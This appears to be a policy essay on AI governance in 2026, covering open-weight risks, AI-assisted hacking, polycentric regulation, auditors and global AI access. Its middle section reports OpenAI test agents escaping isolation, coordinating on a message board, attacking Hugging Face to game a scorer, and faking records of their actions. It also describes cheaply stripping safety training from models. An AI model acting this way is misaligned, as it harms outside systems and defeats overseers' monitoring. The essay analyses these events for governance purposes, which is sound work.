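Open weights are the simplest way to let thousands of people study a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can run open-weight models on their own devices and keep sensitive data private. How useful these models are for safety research depends on how far they lag behind the most advanced models.

The best open-weight models are fairly close behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they were three months behind on average, measured by its index of overall ability. For the period since January 2026, it put the average at four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking and related skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research that found a lag of 6 to 12 months. On any of these figures,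 outsiders can study something close to the frontier within a year, and attackers can use it after the same delay.

Deliberately modifying these models can easily weaken their safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers cheaply reversed models' safety training, in one case spending less than $200 on computing to reverse it in a model with 70 billion parameters. Even harmless additional training can weaken a model's safeguards. Closed models are also vulnerable when developers let customers retrain them, but the developers can withdraw that service.

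Developers may be able to protect models better by removing harmful topics from the original training data. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described evidence that this works better, though it called the available techniques immature overall. A model that never learned a dangerous subject is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse requests about it. This approach suits biological weapons better than hacking, because it is difficult to teach a model to repair software without teaching it how software fails. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that companies have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for models they give away.

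*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends testing open-weight models after malicious retraining, since their original behaviour is a poor guide to the worst that users could do with them. It also recognises that open models spread power and reduce single points of failure. In 2024 a US government agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary.

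In terms of the two sums, publishing weights adds many checkers but is also a launch that nobody can reverse. Each developer can decide to publish alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies in full. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and on each model's risks. Under such a system, a developer might publish a weaker model for everyone and let approved outsiders do interpretability research on a stronger one, using the developer's computers so that the weights stay there. The outsiders would lose some independence, because whoever approves them could keep out awkward critics.

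Restrictions on release may also weaken if people can train models without a company. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe projects that pool volunteers' chips without a central coordinator, unlike the distributed training that companies do across their own data centres. These projects are far behind the leading developers, but if one were fully decentralised, there would be no obvious person to tell to stop.

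### Who should get the best hacking tools

Computer security offers a practical test of restricted and wide access, because defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first.

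If open-weight models trail by six to seven months in these skills, the selected organisations get about half a year before anyone can download a comparable model. This head start is valuable if they make widely used software, because everyone who installs the updates benefits. It does little for a hospital with an old system that none of them maintains. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to get help finding flaws.

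Kapoor and Narayanan also point to fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. For years, fuzzers have been better than people at finding some flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once knock major websites offline.

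The comparison with fuzzers is weaker for turning a flaw into a working attack, which used to take a skilled person. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The history of fuzzers is therefore a poor guide to exploiting flaws, the ability that improved most, though it is still a good guide to finding them.

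The flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, show what happens when flaws are found faster than they are fixed. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers found two critical flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers issued fixes on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. Within five days attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

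AI-assisted checking succeeded here because the defenders learned of the flaws first and had a fix within reach. The success was narrow, though, because millions of site owners then had to install the update before attackers worked out how to use the flaws. The best degree of access changed during the incident. Keeping the finding among a few trusted people would have helped until the fix was ready, but after that the owners needed to hear about it as quickly as possible.

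AI is shortening the time available to repair security flaws. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's programmers publish their changes, so attackers can see from a fix where the flaw was. No restriction on closed models would have prevented this. Software makers could keep each fix private until the update is ready to install, but then outside programmers could not check it first.

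## Spreading the rule-making

Supporters of distributed governance want many bodies to share decisions about which outsiders may examine a model and which developers may release one. The best-developed theory of how that can work comes from the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009.

### What Ostrom found

In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren defined a polycentric system as one with many formally independent centres of decision-making. They were writing about American cities, where dozens of towns, counties and water districts ran services side by side and reformers wanted to merge them. Elinor Ostrom later tested the reformers' case by comparing police forces. Small and medium-sized departments generally patrolled at least as well as large ones serving similar neighbourhoods, but crime laboratories worked best when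 a few of them served many forces.

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is about people who share something that any of them could ruin, such as a pasture, a fishing ground or an irrigation canal. Economists usually recommended private ownership or state control. Ostrom described communities that had made their own rules and kept them for centuries. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers take water from a canal in turn. If one takes too long, the next farmer is waiting and will complain. Elected farmers judge disputes every week, and most fines are small.

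When many such groups exist, each can try a rule that suits its own conditions and copy what works elsewhere. Because their responsibilities overlap, one group may act when another fails to, and each has some reason to watch the others.

Ostrom also studied failures, including overcrowded fishing grounds in Turkey, and worked out what the successful groups had in common. They clearly defined who could use the resource. Their rules suited the place, and most of the people bound by them could help change them. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties began small and rose with repeated offences. People could settle disputes cheaply, and the national government left them free to organise. Large systems consisted of small groups nested inside bigger ones.

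### How well frontier AI fits

Frontier developers are few and easy to identify, and they deal with each other constantly. Smaller authorities still have some freedom to make rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, although the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from acting alone.

The resemblance ends when something goes wrong, because the people who bear the risk of frontier AI are mostly not the people who set the rules for it. A farmer who takes too much water harms neighbours who can see it happen and who elect the court. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests and could not watch them.

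Small penalties for a first offence make sense only if everyone survives it. Testing rules locally has the same limit. States can adopt different rules for self-driving cars and compare the crashes, but they can't safely compare rules for keeping control of a superintelligence this way, because one state's failure could be fatal everywhere. Ostrom's communities also had generations to adjust their rules, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 within about five months.

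Ostrom applied these ideas to a global danger in a 2009 paper on climate change for the World Bank. She argued that cities, states and companies could do useful work without waiting for a worldwide treaty. She also listed possible problems, including contradictory policies, poor certification, free riding and polluters moving to places with weaker rules. All of these problems have counterparts in AI.

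The police research suggests a division of labour. Many authorities can write rules for AI in schools, hospitals or banks, where they know the local conditions. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, like running a crime laboratory, takes scarce experts, and it also takes a lot of compute. A few public institutes could do this testing for many regulators.

### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared centralised and decentralised governance at the international level, using the history of trade, environmental and other regimes. They found that a central body can concentrate political power and avoid duplicated work. It also makes taking part cheaper. If governments negotiate about AI in ten places, only rich countries can send experts to all of them.

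However, central institutions tend to be slow, and if the only institution fails, no other can take over. Strict rules also keep countries out, so rules that every country will sign are usually weak.

Cihon and colleagues are less sure about forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is likely to give it the answer it wants. In the 1980s, the United States and other rich countries moved intellectual property from a specialised United Nations agency into trade negotiations, where they could obtain stricter rules and enforce them with trade penalties. A government might do the same to get round a deadlocked AI body or escape a demanding one.

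They concluded that a well-designed central institution covering related issues could help, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate bodies began to coordinate on their own. Six years later, their warning applies both to a pause and to governance through many bodies. A pause treaty would create the kind of central institution that is hard to redesign, while the many bodies that now deal with AI have so far coordinated mainly by copying each other's wording.

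### Flexible standards and private regulators

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks governments should mostly avoid new AI regulators and licences. *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends professional codes, technical standards and the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Engineers can revise these faster than legislators can amend a statute. Laws that already apply to everyone, such as those on product recalls, consumer protection and the right to sue for damages, serve as a backstop.

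In 2024 Thierer proposed that Congress suspend new state AI laws for a learning period, because fifty sets of rules could be costly, particularly for small companies. Rule-making would then spread to standards bodies and courts but not to state legislatures. The weakness of this approach is that courts award damages after somebody has suffered harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI for part of 2025, would give private bodies a formal role. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a legislature would have a public authority license private organisations to write safety standards and check developers against them. Joining would be voluntary, but developers certified by a licensed organisation would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers did with their models.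 If an organisation did its job negligently, the authority could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

Private bodies could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and several of them could try different standards at once. But they would compete for members, who may prefer a lenient body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities while collecting fees from the banks that issued them. The threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency, provided officials can recognise negligence before a disaster and dare to strip several large companies of protection at once.

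Ball's bargain would have made no difference to OpenAI's liability in July, because no customer had misused anything. OpenAI's own tests did the damage.

### The network in December 2026

The rules now in force and the main proposals give very different people the power to check a developer and to stop it.

| Part of the network | Whom it covers | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
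| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that admit them | The evaluators, on agreed terms | The company |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | A state office receives reports and the attorney general enforces | Nobody, unless a court intervenes |
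| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The European AI Office | The European Commission, within the EU |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers in the US | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The same | The same, with approval before release | The federal government |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The same | The same, with government evaluators inside companies | The federal government |
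| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies that signed | Outside testers "where appropriate" | Whoever could already |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Nobody yet | Independent checks of some kind | Undecided |

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September is short but specific. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training as well as after release, and to prevent unintended hacking. A separate internal team makes sure that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them again. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and must ensure that problems are fixed. Companies would also meet regularly to agree on best practice. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, though President Trump called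 it morally binding. Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access inside a company, could in principle see a danger before anyone decides on a release. What they can do about it depends on their contract. If they may read everything but publish nothing, they can only try to persuade the company. They are much harder to ignore if they have the right to warn a regulator that is able to act on the warning. Amodei wants legislation to place evaluators in the companies, and the SAFE AI Act would use government staff.

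SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. The bill prescribes no particular standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company's framework can therefore be modest, though the company can break the law by ignoring it. Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, says on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page that developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

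Enforcing even that has been difficult. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have already written laws with the same elements, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

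The EU AI Act is the only law in the table that already gives a regulator specific power to keep a general-purpose model off the market. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They apply only in the EU, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

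Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the three bills before Congress would each set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards, so officials might have to argue each case from scratch. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden on developers by requiring approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

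The international declarations are weaker. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories of 9 November, alongside France and Canada. The signatories promised outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to improve on this with a Manchester Compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact has no binding text, and Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should come after international principles.

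### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products. Each agent was a separate copy of a model working on a task, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

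Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, takes the following timeline from OpenAI's later report. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, and one of OpenAI's internal tools raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the intrusion, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

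Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the anomalous activity. OpenAI (2026) stated in July that its security team had discovered it internally. The state of California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. The difference matters because it bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked late or not at all. OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity in May, and Basu cites a *New York Times* report that executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

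### Who had to be told

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident in identical words. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to cause it, and it must show materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this last condition would be the hardest to prove.

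California officials agreed that the law did not apply. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Sixteen days after that hearing, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched ways to fake or delete records of their own actions. They found small successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents' stated aim was to fool an automatic scorer rather than people, so the finding doesn't settle the legal question, but it is plainly relevant to whether they used deception. Arnold and Llerena had foreseen the difficulty in July. Officials are supposed to judge an incident from the facts in a company's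 report, but under these laws the company must establish those facts before it has to report anything.

### Who investigated, and on whose terms

OpenAI investigated itself, advised by the security company CrowdStrike and overseen by a committee of OpenAI's board. It also invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine what the agents had done. The three spent six days in all on OpenAI's premises, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

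The visit was useful because it led to a different explanation of the break-in. In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already found a way to generate the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. A company that believed the first explanation might have hidden the answer keys more carefully and missed the larger problem.

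But the investigators could look only at events from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the planned repairs, and the company could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the report was good but left open what OpenAI knew and when. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own 37-page report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents, which would help to show how much pressure the agents were under to cheat.

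California then began an investigation that OpenAI could not limit by contract. At the end of September, the state attorney general announced a formal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53.

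This is good evidence for Thierer's view that old, general laws can apply to new technology. But it took four months just to reach the complaint stage, and a court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### What changed and what nobody could order

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had taken part, tightened its test environment and paused some training. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In early September, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Two weeks later, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom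 orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, which would go well beyond reading transcripts.

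Before the attack, no regulator had a duty to inspect the tests. Afterwards, no official had specific authority to order OpenAI to stop them, switch off the model or admit investigators immediately. Members of Congress asked for records with little success. The federal government did have some power to improvise, and in June it had used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. But those controls cover who may use a model, and nobody outside OpenAI was using the prototype.

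A veto over releases would not have helped either, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. The approval that Schiff's bill requires, for example, would not have applied to it unless the law also covered internal testing.

### The same gap in three laws

In Ostrom's theory, several authorities try different rules and learn from the results. Three states that use the same definition of an incident are testing only one. Copying the definition spared companies some legal work, but it also repeated the omission.

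Arnold and Llerena would require short reports about a much wider range of events, including security failures and unexpected abilities in models that no customer has used. Companies could submit routine reports periodically and send only a brief notice while they deal with an emergency. Agencies would need the power to update the definition of a reportable event, to investigate, and to share what they learn. Sharing matters because a state office can do little with a warning about national security, and some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal assessments.

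A national regulator could have made the same mistake in its definition, and then no state would have been free to correct it. Overlapping laws helped in this case, since the attorney general could turn to others when SB 53 failed. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, might have helped sooner, because it would have required annual outside audits and the means to shut a model down. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the incident, but nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw in time.

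### Moving to the laxest jurisdiction

Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with light rules. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands account for more than two-fifths of the world's shipping tonnage, although few of the owners live there. An AI company could likewise put its headquarters or training runs wherever the law is weakest, and governments could compete for the investment.

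Shipping also suggests a remedy. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports, and they can detain an unsafe ship whatever flag it flies. The EU AI Act similarly applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, so a developer can avoid it only by giving up its customers there. If a company finds it cheaper to build one product for every market, the rules of the strictest large market may become the standard for all of them.

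Controls on market entry protect people from products, but they don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. To check such a model, authorities would have to inspect data centres, which brings back the problem of finding the chips.

Instead of relocating, companies can also try to change which level of government makes the rules. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October that would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to change it. OpenAI prefers what it calls reverse federalism, in which states adopt compatible rules that later become a national standard.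 Calvin responded that this sounded like normal federalism.

### Auditors who depend on the company

METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure on its judgement, but it still needs companies to invite it back. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may lose access, and developers can choose evaluators who are unlikely to do so.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013). Plants there usually chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some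 of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

AI governance could borrow most of this. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign evaluators and check a sample of their work. Random assignment will achieve less while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and no instrument measures deception the way a probe measures smoke. A legal right of access would help more, because evaluators could then displease a developer without losing access to its models.

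Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to see things as its employees do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, is separate from the aviation regulator so that it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Similarly, when an AI company's safeguards fail, the evaluators who approved them should not be the only investigators.

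### Capture, of many regulators or of one

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies care intensely about the details of a rule, which the public hardly follows. A large company can also afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor, and may welcome a strict rule for that reason alone. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks made this accusation, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

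There is evidence of influence in several directions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. After the break-in, it asked for SB 53 to be strengthened with a narrow duty covering "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. That wording closely fits the break-in but might not cover a different kind of accident. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. Mission Local reports that people who work at the two companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars supporting Wiener, who ran for Congress in 2026 and has criticised the industry.

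Not all of this is capture. A company that has just lost control of its models may sincerely want better rules, and its employees may give money to a candidate because they are frightened. A rule's effects are a more useful guide than its supporters' motives. Exempting small developers from the heavier duties, as SB 53 does, weakens the charge that big companies are using safety to shut out competitors. A clause that cancels state laws without an equally strict replacement deserves more suspicion.

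A single strong regulator would be the only one the companies had to win over, though some people conclude that it would resist them better because it would have more staff and a higher profile. The US Federal Aviation Administration was as expert as any regulator in its field, and it let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the American regulator the day after that.

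Having several regulators therefore helped, but only after the second crash. Until then, foreign authorities had largely accepted the American certificate and so repeated the American regulator's error, as happens with AI checkers that make the same mistakes. Europe later insisted on its own review before it let the aircraft fly again. A network of AI regulators will protect people from a captured member only if the others run their own tests and can act on the results. At present, the European Commission is the only regulator in the table that can legally keep a model out of its market, and it cannot stop what a company does with that model in an American data centre.

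## Comparing who gains and who holds power

Supporters of distribution expect it to make AI safer and to share its benefits more fairly. Those benefits include using AI, earning income from it and having a say in how companies build it, and a country can have one without the others. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have the world's highest rates of AI use but no leading developers, while the United States has most of the leading developers and ranks 21st in use.

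### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. Microsoft starts with anonymous data from its own software and adjusts for internet access and devices that run other systems. The figures are therefore probably least reliable where most people go online only by phone. The last row of the table comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition. The Global North consists mainly of rich countries and the Global South of developing ones.

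| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes a widening divide, with use growing nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South, which is true in percentage points. Relative to its starting level, use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period, so the South has roughly kept pace without catching up. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports that a United Nations panel is worried that AI's rapid and uneven spread will make the world less equal.

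The averages don't show how few people use AI in the poorest countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap widens sharply where GDP per person is below $20,000, and that fewer than 10% of working-age people use AI in some of the least developed nations. Google also found that AI use per person closely tracks GDP per person, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times.

Much of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South comes from unequal internet access, which has little to do with AI companies. About 66% of people in the South use the internet, compared with 90% in the North. In early 2026, the number of AI users was equal to about 23% of internet users in the South and 31% in the North. If the South had the North's internet access and its internet users took up AI at the present rate, about 21% of people there would use AI, and the gap would fall from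 12.1 percentage points to 6.4. Adding another AI developer would not help people who have no internet connection or no electricity.

Language is also an obstacle, which better models can reduce. Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text online, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. In South Korea, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% by mid-2026. Microsoft traces the start of this rise to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. So access can spread quickly when one large company improves a closed model, even if the number of developers doesn't grow.

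### What cheap open-weight models have changed

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and offers a free chatbot. Microsoft estimated that use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, which suggests that cheap models reach people whom American companies serve poorly. Yet the ratio between North and South didn't fall as these models spread, though it might have risen without them.

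Open weights may matter more to organisations than to people looking for a chatbot. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building enormous general-purpose models, but that they have to adapt AI to local languages, institutions and data as well as import tools. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends affordable "small AI" for particular tasks. A local team can build such a tool from a published model without asking the developer, and can keep using it even if the developer later raises its prices or leaves the country.

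A team that builds on another company's open-weight model has some say over its own product but none over the company's next model. For example, AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, builds models for Southeast Asian languages on top of open-weight models from companies such as Google and Alibaba. It can choose the languages and the local examples, but if those companies stopped publishing their weights, it would have to keep using old models or find the money to train its own.

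### Where the chips are and who earns the money

Who earns income from AI depends more on who owns the chips than on how many developers there are. Suppose a service for farmers pays $100 a month to use a closed model, with $50 going to the data centre and $50 to the developer. If the service switches to an open-weight model of the same size, it saves the developer's $50 but still pays the data centre. The service gains from this competition, but the owner of the chips earns as much as before.

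Few countries own many chips. Microsoft reports that the United States and China host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, and five American companies own most AI compute. Even China is a long way behind the United States, with around 2 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 13%, by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, though comparing single sites overstates the difference between the two countries.

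The effect on wages is less clear. Microsoft reports that US employment of software developers rose 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, although AI can now write much of their code. Cheaper software may have led companies to order more of it. These figures cover one occupation in one rich country, and Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, says it is too early to know the full effect.

Having many developers has helped to lower prices and made AI easier to adapt to local needs, but there is little sign that it has spread ownership. Taxes, internet cables and schools would do more for people who have so far been left out of AI's benefits. Governments could act on all three whether there were five frontier developers or fifty, and with or without a pause.

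### Who would wait during a pause

A pause would make patients everywhere wait longer for treatments that depend on stronger models. Poorer countries might lose less than rich ones at first, because so many of their people have not yet used existing models. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided governments improve electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. A pause would not prevent these improvements. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* reports the bank's hope that AI will bring medical, legal, educational and agricultural services to billions of people who lack them. Much of this could begin with today's models.

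The effect on small languages depends on how negotiators write the rules. The amount of computation needed for training is roughly

FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

Adapting an existing model with 70 billion parameters to a new language, using 10 billion tokens of text, would take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would allow this without permission, because its monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP. Many small languages have far less than 10 billion tokens of text online. But if the quickest way to improve AI in Lao is to build a better general model, as it seems to have been in Korean, Lao speakers would have to wait for that model.

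A longer pause would be worse for poorer countries. Once they had electricity, internet connections and trained staff, the limits of the old models would hold them back. Rich countries would already have used the same models for years.

Countries that hope to build frontier AI would lose sooner. Under the draft treaty, nobody could train a new model above the compute cap, but owners could keep using models that had already passed it. Most of those models come from American and Chinese companies. The cap would therefore preserve their advantage even though it applied to everyone, much as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons does for the five nuclear powers it recognises. Open weights soften the effect by letting latecomers use many of the models, though usually not the best ones. Countries outside the agreement would do worse still, because Scher and colleagues would deny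 them AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

Companies with the best models could profit from a pause. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, reprinted from The Conversation, argues that a slowdown would let overstretched laboratories concentrate on profits, and that expensive safety standards and chip export limits could stop smaller and Chinese rivals from catching up. A laboratory could keep selling its current model without paying to develop the next one. But it would lose the revenue a better model would have earned, and open-weight rivals just below the limit would eventually match its product. The advantage would probably be greatest in the first year or two.

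### Who would gain time

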